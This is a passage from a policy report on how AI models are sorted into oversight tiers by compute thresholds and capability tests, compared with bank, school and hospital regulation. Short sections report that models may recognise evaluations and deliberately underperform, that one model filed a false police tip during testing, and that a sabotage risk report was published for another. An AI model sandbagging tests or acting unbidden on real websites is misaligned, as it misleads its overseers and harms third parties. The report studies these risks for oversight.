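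Without a second test, such a rule would put harmless models from large companies under the same supervision as dangerous ones. It would also miss small companies. A start-up that copies published training methods, or retrains a powerful model released by someone else, might have little revenue and a tiny research budget.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that California's advisers have recommended going further, with safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing both during training and after release, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much testing a small company must pay for. If standards applied to every developer, a company below a compute threshold would no longer be exempt from all oversight, but the state would still have to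 find the companies that never came forward.

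## Capability tests as the screen for stronger safeguards

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the largest developers also test their models for specific dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that calls for stronger safeguards once a model can, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon. Each company sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and interprets the results.

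In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each put a model in a higher tier because their tests could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold, although neither company had shown that it had. This practice keeps a model from being placed in too low a tier when test results are unclear, but it doesn't help when the tests wrongly indicate that the model is below the threshold.

### The thresholds in three company policies

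The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is older, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it is still the basis for how the company manages the most serious risks. The table compares the three documents' main thresholds for biological weapons.

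| Company | A model reaches the threshold if it can... | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keeps safeguards at least as strong as its "ASL-3" set, which includes filters on harmful answers and protection against theft |
| OpenAI ("High") | Meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm | Doesn't release the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk |
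| Google DeepMind ("critical capability level") | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Assesses the remaining risk, writes a safety case and obtains internal approval before outside release |

OpenAI also has a "Critical" tier, which requires safeguards while the model is still in development. Google DeepMind recently added a lower tier for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. It also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so a model gets a closer look before it becomes dangerous.

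Words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully" don't correspond to any measurement, unlike a count of training operations. Exam scores don't show that a model would help a novice in a laboratory, so somebody at the company has to decide how much they imply about real attacks.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The original 2023 version included a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

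Anthropic (2026) replaced this policy with a third version on 24 February. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

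Under the new policy, a model can be in the right tier and still lack the safeguards that Anthropic thinks the tier needs. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans for that tier include security research, logs of all critical development work, and regular tests of the model's behaviour, but Anthropic does not guarantee that it will meet the recommended standard.

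Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. It remains free to pause for other reasons, and did so in November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) presented the decision alongside proposals for legislation.

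### ChatGPT agent: from automated tests to a decision

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can search the web, operate websites and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows how the company moved from inexpensive tests to a decision about safeguards. Testers mostly used a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse, so that they could measure the model's ability rather than its willingness to help.

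The first stage consisted of automated tests. Three of them compared the model with people.

| Test | ChatGPT agent compared with other models | ChatGPT agent compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| 350 questions on fixing virology experiments | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
| 108 questions on fixing faulty laboratory protocols | Highest score | Below the median expert score of 42% |
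| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | Above 63%, as were all the others | Above the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts (63%) but no higher than the experts' consensus score (80%) |

The results differed on whether the model matched an expert. Small changes in method can also affect scores on the protocol test. OpenAI had earlier reported that its o3 model scored 43% with web access, one point above the median expert. After OpenAI did more to stop models from finding the answers online, o3 scored below the median expert.

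Eight experts from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested the model directly and found that it performed at about o3's level on most tasks but better on those that required combining several sources. Seven other specialists spent three to five hours each with the model and gave its success an average rating of about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

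OpenAI concluded that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice, but it treated the model as High anyway. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together put a model over it. Suppose the threshold is 100 on some ability scale and successive models score 91, 95, 99 and 103. If the test can't reliably detect a difference of four points, a company that compares each model only with the previous one may never notice that the threshold has been crossed.

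OpenAI had prepared for this decision. In June 2025, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* predicted that upcoming models would reach the High level. Fortune (2025) reports that the resulting safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. An OpenAI staff member said that releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible."

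The decision applied only to biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3, so OpenAI kept it below the High threshold for that risk.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are increasingly strong sets of safeguards. Until May 2025, all its models had operated under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and defending them against opportunistic theft. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

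According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to stay in the lower tier. But it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close to the threshold. Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to its next most advanced model even if the tests did not show a need, which would give it practice with the new safeguards before they became essential.

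Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 lists biological tests, including expert testing, long virology tasks, knowledge questions and a trial with human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

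*Claude 4*, a technical primer, reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. Opus 4 therefore raised scores by a factor of about 2.5, just below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had set. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, raised scores by a factor of 1.7.

The trial was too small to show which side of the limit Opus 4 was on. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the factor would have been about 2.9 and the model would have exceeded the limit. Given the margins on both scores, the factor could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12).

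The participants also wrote plans and did no laboratory work, so their scores are only indirect evidence about weapons. Prompted by the Opus 4 decision, Ho and Berg examine whether such tests can show that a model would help an amateur build a weapon, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

Anthropic also relied on evidence from outside the trial. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on several related tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic still had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan said the company was not certain of the danger but had not ruled it out. Sonnet 4 had improved less and stayed in the lower tier.

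ASL-3 added filters that check requests and answers in real time, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's computers. Because a model's files are very large, this limit would slow a thief copying them and give the company more time to notice.

### Moving up when danger cannot be ruled out

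Anthropic explains that the policy then in force required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The company therefore had to show that a model qualified for the lower tier.

This rule can greatly increase sensitivity when many results are unclear. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, ten of which are dangerous.

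| | Tests show danger | Result unclear | Tests appear to rule danger out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models (10) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless models (90) | 1 | 17 | 72 |

If the developer moves a model to a higher tier only when tests show a clear sign of danger, it catches four of the ten dangerous models and wrongly moves up one harmless model. If it also moves up models with unclear results, it catches nine dangerous models and wrongly moves up 18 harmless ones. Sensitivity rises from 40% to 90%, while specificity falls from 99% to 80%. Neither rule catches the dangerous model that the tests wrongly cleared.

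Over-tiering burdens users and developers with unnecessary safeguards. Anthropic expected its filters to block some legitimate requests and to moderately increase the computing cost of running the model. A biologist who studies dangerous viruses is more likely than most users to run into the filters, so Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It also reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if later tests showed that the model did not need the higher tier, so a mistaken precautionary decision need not be permanent.

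Caution does more harm when it delays a release. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September Google at first withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public. Researchers and businesses that would have used it safely had to wait too.

### Precaution in later models

OpenAI soon applied the same reasoning to the reasoning version of GPT-5, which its *GPT-5 System Card* treats as High in biology, as the company had treated ChatGPT agent. By 2026, a High rating could rest on test results rather than caution for at least one model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* reports that this model, built for the life sciences, met the High threshold in biological and chemical tests but not the Critical one. OpenAI has since said that it is applying the principle behind its 2025 biology preparations to the cyber abilities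 of its Astra models.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for models that could automate AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to the analysis its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had committed to such reports for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it did not first have to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

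Anthropic later redefined the threshold around the speed of AI progress. Under the current policy, the threshold is met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects progress at double the previous rate. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had probably not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card was about a single model and the statement to investors was about the company's research as a whole.

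A threshold based on expectations gives a company time to prepare safeguards. But two people with the same test results could disagree about whether a model meets it, and an outsider would struggle to prove either wrong. If companies eventually place every leading model in the upper tier as a precaution, the tier will no longer distinguish between those models, and the companies will need a higher threshold to decide which ones require even more protection.

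### Tests that do not reach a model's full ability

*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best possible performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so it mostly causes under-tiering. OpenAI describes its results for ChatGPT agent as a lower bound, because better instructions, further training or more time might have revealed more capability.

The number of attempts alone can change a test result. A model that solves a hacking exercise in 10% of its attempts will probably fail if it tries once, but has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 tries. OpenAI gave its models 12 attempts at many of its hacking tests for this reason. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, although it thought the risk of seriously underestimating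 its models was low.

A product update during a capability test can make the results misleading. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten questions from each of two private exams, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. In each exam, o3 usually failed five of the questions and always answered the other five correctly. During the test, ChatGPT agent apparently switched from long chains of searches and reasoning to answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's. A company that looked only at the scores might have concluded that ChatGPT agent was safer than o3.

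### Tests that no longer separate models

Like the MMLU exam, a test of dangerous abilities can become *saturated*, with scores so high that it no longer distinguishes between models. The virology test in the earlier table was close to this point as a screen in 2025. Every model OpenAI tested beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, released more than a year before. A threshold at the human average would therefore have put all of them in the same tier.

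When models saturate a test, a company that relies on it can place them in too high or too low a tier. If it moves up every model that beats the average person, it will include weak models whose knowledge of virology doesn't extend to practical work. If it instead moves up only models that score higher than earlier ones, it could miss a dangerous model, because a model can become more useful without scoring higher. ChatGPT agent showed no improvement on this test, even though experts found it more useful for tasks that required several sources.

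Replacing an easy test with a harder one makes models harder to compare over time. When OpenAI replaced its hacking exercises with more recent ones, models scored roughly 30–50% lower. OpenAI had to retest o3 and another earlier model on the new set to know whether ChatGPT agent had improved.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. It might act more carefully than it would with real users, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. Low scores would then be a poor measure of what the model can do, however good the questions were.

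Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. For a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The figure was 92% for people and would be 50% for guessing.

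The study shows that models could often recognise a test in 2025, but not that they changed their behaviour as a result. Developers take that possibility seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

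### Abilities that grow after release

Developers keep giving models new tools, such as web search and the ability to run code. A test done before a tool was added may underestimate what people can do with the model.

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3 but has more tools, and SecureBio tested what difference the tools made. It chose ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the questions were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would get four or more right about one time in 20, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

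The gain was also limited to certain tasks. On 15 hard virology questions, ChatGPT agent failed just as o3 had. A tester who used only these questions would have concluded that the extra tools made no difference.

Google DeepMind tries to allow for later improvements by testing models with the kinds of tools people are likely to build around them. It also checks new versions after further training, but fully assesses them only if their abilities have meaningfully increased and the increase could undermine the reasons for considering the model safe. This saves effort on minor updates, but the lighter check is itself a screen and can miss an important change.

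### Claude Haiku 4.5 and the false police tip

A tier based on biological risk gives little information about a model's other behaviour, much as a test of reading speed gives little information about comprehension. The filters Anthropic introduced with ASL-3 initially screened only for help with biological weapons. The company said its ASL-3 measures for released models were not meant to address unrelated problems.

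*Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* explains that Anthropic released the small, inexpensive model under ASL-2 in October 2025 because tests had found that it posed only limited weapons risks. In July 2026 the model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic described the tip in October 2026 as one of several unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

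The police site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The published accounts do not attribute the delay to the model's tier. Filters for biological weapons are not designed to stop a false police tip, so moving Haiku 4.5 to ASL-3 would not have been an obvious remedy.

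The weapons tests may have been right about Haiku 4.5, but a "low risk" result in biology does not justify monitoring the model less closely when it can act on the internet. Anthropic's current policy has a separate threshold for models that might sabotage important work, though it covers only sabotage that could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. An incident like the false tip falls well below that threshold, so ordinary monitoring has to catch such cases.

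### Who checks a company's decision

A company that tests its own model has a reason to prefer the lower tier, as a provider does under the EU's AI Act. Outside experts can reduce this problem, but their influence depends on what they are allowed to see and who makes the final decision. For example, SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI decided how to classify it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs.

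Google DeepMind's framework also leaves the decision to an internal body. A newsletter review, Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower tier but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic's written policy goes further. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must obtain an outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that a reasonable safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish their disagreements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases.

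Anthropic itself decides whether the first condition holds, so a model it wrongly places below the threshold can also go without the outside review. The November announcement makes the condition harder to apply. Anthropic has said that the threshold is met, but the policy requires a review only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 had crossed it.

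About once a year, Anthropic also has an outside party check whether it has followed its policy. The check covers procedure, not the quality of the conclusions, so an auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran every required test and published every report on time without asking whether the tests were good enough to find a dangerous ability.

On 29 September 2026, the leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist.

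If the auditors review only paperwork, they will not discover a model that passed because its testers allowed too few attempts or tested it without the tools that customers use. To find such a model, they would need to repeat some of the tests themselves, including on models that the company has already placed in the lower tier.

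## How harm from a wrong tier grows: the cases compared

Putting a dangerous AI system in too low a tier causes harm only if the higher tier's duties would have prevented that harm and nobody corrects the mistake in time. No AI case yet has records of every step from misclassification to harm. The fullest records come from banking and from English schools, where regulators gave some institutions lighter oversight and later examined what they had missed. In a simple model, how long a mistake lasts can matter more than how accurate the first screen was.

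### A bank that outgrew its tier

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, then reviewed its own part in the failure. The Federal Reserve sorts most banks by size, and those with at least $100 billion in assets get stricter rules and larger supervisory teams. Until 2018 the threshold was $50 billion. Raising it delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years, and the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The bank was in the correct tier under the rule, but the rule did not reflect its true risk, as can happen with an AI model trained with slightly less compute than a legal threshold.

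While the bank was in the lower tier, supervisors gathered less evidence about it. They scheduled over 40% fewer hours for it in 2020 than in 2017, partly because of the pandemic, and did only limited reviews of its *liquidity*, its ability to pay customers who want their money back. Much of its funding came from large uninsured deposits, which customers had good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, but a common measure for banks of that size made the funding look stable.

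The bank moved to the upper tier in February 2021, and its supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20. The new team inherited the old satisfactory ratings and treated them as the default view. In November 2021 examiners found six weaknesses in how the bank managed liquidity, but staff questioned whether they could reasonably change a rating issued that July. The first downgrade came in August 2022. Because the rules allowed a long transition, some of the stricter duties still did not apply two years after the regulator had corrected the bank's tier, and its first official stress test was not due until 2024. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

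It is hard to say how much the tier mattered. The Federal Reserve blames the bank's directors and managers first and warns that a single failure can't show how much each cause contributed. It estimates that under the rules in force before 2019, the bank would have had about 9% less in easily sold assets than required in December 2022. But the bank might have limited its size or foreign business to avoid those rules. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues in *A mea culpa from the Fed* that the Fed's review blames the looser rules when it should blame inflation and the central bank's own monetary tightening. Looser rules and rising interest rates could both have contributed, since rising rates exposed a weakness that stricter supervision might have reduced.

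### Northern Rock and the missing trigger

In early 2006 Britain's Financial Services Authority put Northern Rock, a former building society, in its lightest regime and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, a trade-press summary of the authority's internal audit, reports that supervisors did not have to give the review panel any serious financial analysis and had no set triggers for reconsidering how closely to watch the bank.

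Customers rushed to withdraw their savings in September 2007. Even on the old two-year schedule, the next major review would not have come until early 2008. To hold a major review sooner, the authority would have needed a trigger tied to a change it could see, such as in the bank's growth or its dependence on borrowing from financial markets. The Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* to Parliament held the directors mainly responsible but concluded that the authority had "systematically failed" in its duty.

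### An old label that parents trusted

From 2012 to 2020, England's lightest tier of school inspection was for schools rated outstanding, which were exempt from routine inspection. Ofsted, the inspection agency, still checked data such as results and complaints, and could visit if something looked wrong. *A return to inspection* (Ofsted, 2022) reports that after the exemption ended, inspectors re-graded 371 of these schools in 2021/22. On average, the schools had gone more than 13 years without an inspection. Only 17% kept the top grade, 62% dropped to good, and 21% fell to one of the two lowest grades. Repeated data checks had not raised enough concern to prompt a visit to these schools.

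The figures probably overstate how unreliable the old grades were across all exempt schools. Inspectors went first to those that had waited longest, and the inspection criteria had changed, so a school could get a lower grade without getting worse. Whittaker reports in *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* that 40% kept the top grade in a later year. Even so, 21% of the re-graded primary schools were in the two lowest grades, compared with 10% of all primary schools.

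The Department for Education's *88% of schools now rated good or outstanding* (2022) says that parents rely heavily on these ratings and that the exemption deprived them of up-to-date information. A family choosing a school in 2019 might have relied on a judgement made in 2006. The inspection results don't show whether children learned less as a result, so the link between an outdated rating and harm is an inference.

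### The same steps for AI systems

A similar sequence could occur under the EU's AI Act. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, writes that companies must monitor a high-risk system after it goes on sale, report serious incidents, and reassess the system after a substantial change. If a provider wrongly puts a dangerous system in the minimal-risk tier, the Act does not require anyone to report its first accident or reassess it after an update.

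A system can also become more dangerous without any change by its developer. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that a model that is low-risk on its own can produce high-risk results once a company builds it into a larger decision process. The paper gives no data, but the mechanism is plausible. Suppose an insurer buys a program that summarises letters and later uses the summaries to decide which claims to pay. An omission from a summary can now cost a customer money, even though the program is the same. Its developer may not know about the new use, and an authority probably won't either.

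The table separates what records show from what remains inference.

| Step | Best evidence outside AI | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter duties don't apply | Silicon Valley Bank had no stress test due until 2024 | The EU and California laws limit their main duties to the upper tier |
| Nobody collects evidence of the mistake | The bank had only limited liquidity reviews | Inference from the same laws |
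| Nothing prompts a new screening | Some English schools went over 13 years without an inspection | Inference |
| Others rely on the label | The bank's new supervisors relied on its old ratings | Inference |
| Harm follows | Pupils under Texas's enrolment target finished high school less often | No documented case caused by a wrong tier |
| Correction comes late | The bank's first downgrade came seven months before it failed | Inference |

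### A model of preventable harm

The size of the harm depends on how many dangerous systems the screen misses, how much damage each one does, and how long the mistake lasts. Multiplying these together gives a rough estimate:

Preventable harm = number of systems × base rate × (1 − sensitivity) × harm rate × share the higher tier would prevent × time until correction

In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, with a base rate of 15% and a sensitivity of 80%, the screen misses 30 high-risk systems. If each causes 0.2 incidents a year and nobody corrects the mistakes for three years, they cause 18 incidents. If the higher tier prevents half of such incidents, correct classification would have prevented nine. Apart from the base rate, these numbers are invented.

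| Change to the example | Calculation | Preventable incidents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 | 9 |
| Sensitivity rises to 90% | 15 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 | 4.5 |
| Correction takes six months | 30 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 15 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The higher tier prevents nothing | 30 × 0.2 × 0 × 3 | 0 |
| The higher tier causes 10% more incidents | 30 × 0.2 × (−0.1) × 3 | −1.8 |

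Reducing incidents to 1.5 through accuracy alone would require a screen with a sensitivity of about 97%, higher than any reading test in the earlier comparison achieved. But faster correction helps only if the harm is spread over time. If an employer uses a faulty hiring tool for one large recruitment round and then stops, correcting the tier six months later prevents none of that harm.

In the last row, the misses avoid 1.8 incidents that the higher tier would have caused. This could happen if, for example, the higher tier's paperwork kept engineers from fixing faults. The American national evaluation of tiered reading support found a similar problem among borderline first-graders.

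The factors also affect one another. A regulator that raises sensitivity by lowering its cut-off puts more systems in the upper tier, and each may get a more hurried review. In the example, the 120 systems that the screen already catches would cause 72 incidents over three years without the upper tier, which prevents half of them, or 36. Raising sensitivity to 90% would halve the number of missed systems and bring the number caught to 135. The upper tier would then prevent 40.5 incidents if the reviews stayed as good. If hurried reviews prevented only 40% of incidents instead of half, it would prevent 32.4, and more incidents would occur than before the change.

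### How a missing report prolongs the mistake

The calculation treats the delay as fixed, but a miss can lengthen it. If a law requires incident reports only for high-tier systems, the authority is least likely to hear about accidents involving systems it has wrongly placed in a lower tier.

Suppose an authority moves a system to the higher tier as soon as it hears of one incident. Each system has incidents at random, at a rate of 0.2 a year. The table shows the average delay with and without a scheduled review that corrects every remaining mistake after three years.

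| Incidents that reach the authority | Average delay with no scheduled review | Average delay with a review after three years | Preventable incidents with the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 years | 2.3 years | 6.8 |
| One in ten | 50 years | 2.9 years | 8.7 |
| None | No correction | 3 years | 9 |

Without a scheduled review, an authority that hears of only one incident in ten would correct about 18% of misclassifications within ten years. Many of the other misclassified systems would probably go out of use before anyone noticed the error. The scheduled review limits the damage from missing reports because it doesn't depend on complaints.

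Reporting makes a bigger difference for systems that cause harm often. If a system causes two incidents a year and all of them are reported, the authority would correct a wrong tier after about six months on average. If only one incident in ten were reported, the average delay would be 2.3 years, even with the three-year review. For a system that causes harm rarely but severely, the first report may arrive only after the damage the tier was meant to prevent.

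Frequent checks may be less useful than this suggests. Black and Baldwin cite research in which longer gaps between inspections had little or no effect on how quickly firms' compliance declined. If firms rarely get worse between visits, an agency can safely visit them less often. But leaving a firm in the wrong tier is still unsafe, because a firm that was dangerous from the start goes on causing harm even if its behaviour never changes. Officials in Black and Baldwin's survey said they often learned of changes in risk from complaints, so agencies face the reporting problem too.

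### How much risk the low tier contains

The model includes some harm that a regulator has chosen not to spend money preventing. Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues explain that risk-based regulation tries to limit only harms above an acceptable level. An agency can sensibly choose to accept the remaining harm only if it knows roughly how much risk its low tier contains.

In 2013 the Care Quality Commission, England's hospital regulator, began to combine about 150 indicators, such as death rates and staff surveys, into a single risk score for each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). It planned to use such scores to choose which trusts to inspect, but first it committed to inspecting all of them. This gave a rare chance to check the scores against inspection results. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) did so for 103 inspections.

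| Risk score before the visit | Inspectors found poor performance | Inspectors found good performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three higher-risk bands | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Three lower-risk bands | 43 | 10 | 53 |

The score's sensitivity was 48% (39 of 82) and its specificity was also 48% (10 of 21), so it did about as well as a coin toss. Only six of the 13 trusts that inspectors rated "inadequate", the lowest rating, had been in the highest risk band. If the commission had inspected only trusts with high scores, it would have found that 78% of them performed poorly and might have thought the score was working. It learned otherwise because it also inspected trusts with lower scores, 81% of which performed poorly.

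Human judgement can err in the same direction. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, report that some regulators checked their old assessments against later events and found that supervisors had routinely overestimated firms' management and controls by about 30%. That mistake matters most for firms whose work is dangerous and whose low rating depends on good management. An AI developer that stays in a low tier because of its safeguards is in a similar position.

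### The cases compared

The table compares the three school cases with the four AI schemes.

| Case | Who assigns the tier | What they gain from a low tier | Reference standard | Re-screening of the low tier | Who suffers from a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading support | School | Teaching time for other pupils | Later reading test for every pupil studied | Typically three times a year in early grades | Mainly the child |
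| Florida gifted classes | District, usually after a referral | Fewer places and IQ tests to pay for | IQ test, but only for referred pupils | One universal test in second grade, while it lasted | Mainly the child |
| Texas special education | School district | Lower costs and a better state grade | None for children whom nobody evaluated | Mostly when someone asked | The child, and possibly classmates |
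| EU AI Act | Provider | Lower compliance costs | None yet | No fixed schedule | Potentially everyone the system assesses |
| New York hiring law | Employer | No audit to buy or publish | State recheck of 32 companies with published audits | No fixed schedule | Potentially many applicants |
| Compute thresholds | Developer, from its own records | Fewer tests and reports | Training records for compute, but nothing comparable for danger | When further training adds operations | Potentially the public |
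| Company capability tests | Developer | Faster release and cheaper safeguards | None that outsiders agree on | When a new version seems more capable | Potentially the public |

In every row, whoever assigns the tier gains something from a low one, but the gains differ in kind. A school that leaves a child in ordinary classes can give the place that child would have taken to another who may need it, while a company that avoids an audit saves what the audit would have cost.

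The schemes differ most in how easily someone can discover a miss. Reading researchers later test pupils from both tiers, and England's hospital inspectors did the same with trusts. In the four AI schemes, nobody yet follows up a whole group of systems across all tiers.

### How far the comparison with schools holds

Unlike a six-year-old taking a reading test, an AI provider may choose its own tier and save money by entering a low one. The published accuracy of reading tests comes from a setting where nobody is trying to beat the test, so an equally good test of AI systems would probably miss more. Paz argues that companies may split or rebrand a system to stay below a regulatory threshold. The evidence from Silicon Valley Bank is firmer. When the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive large withdrawals, its managers switched to less cautious assumptions, which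 hid some of the risk.

The Texas case is closer to AI regulation than the reading studies are, because Texas districts benefited from keeping pupils out of the upper tier. A small penalty changed how they treated thousands of children. Modest fines may therefore not keep AI providers honest when a low tier saves them much more.

Schools can also find out within a few years whether a child learned to read. An AI authority may have to rely on inspectors' judgement, which the company can influence. *Accounting for failure*, a study of English health regulation, quotes an insider who said hospitals prepared for inspectors by "sending people who are a bit smelly on leave for the day". Unannounced visits helped counter this. An AI company that knows what an auditor will examine could likewise prepare its best-documented product and say little about the others.

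Harm is also distributed differently in the two cases. A missed reading difficulty mainly affects one child, so 30 misses do roughly 30 times as much harm as one. A single hiring tool can reject thousands of applicants. If one of the 30 missed systems in the model causes most of the harm, the average of 0.2 incidents a year describes the danger poorly. A regulator that checks 20 of the 795 low-tier systems at random would have only a 2.5% chance of checking that system.

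Because of these differences, an AI regulator can't use the schools' figures. A reading test's sensitivity doesn't predict how well a provider will classify its own product, and a child's lost months of reading progress can't be converted into a number of AI incidents. The calculations about gates still apply, since they don't depend on anyone's motives. Florida's lesson about cases that never reach the test also applies, and companies have more reason than parents to keep a case from being tested.

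Showing that the higher tier works is at least as important for AI as it is for schools. Schools can compare children on either side of a cut-off, but an AI authority may have too few systems and incidents to make such a comparison. It could move systems into the higher tier for years without learning whether that prevents any harm.

The lesson about delay applies only partly to AI. A struggling reader who waits eight weeks misses some lessons but can still have others later. If an AI model helps someone build a weapon in its first week of release, a correction in the second week comes too late. For such a model, the accuracy of the first screen matters much more than in the example of nine incidents.

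## Screening designs that reduce under-tiering

Seven changes to a screening scheme could reduce the number of dangerous AI systems in the low tier, or the harm they do there. Most have a track record in schools, tax audits, workplace safety or medical devices. AI companies and lawmakers have adopted parts of several, but nobody has measured whether these changes increase the number of dangerous systems caught.

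| Design | What it reduces | Where others have used it | Use in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
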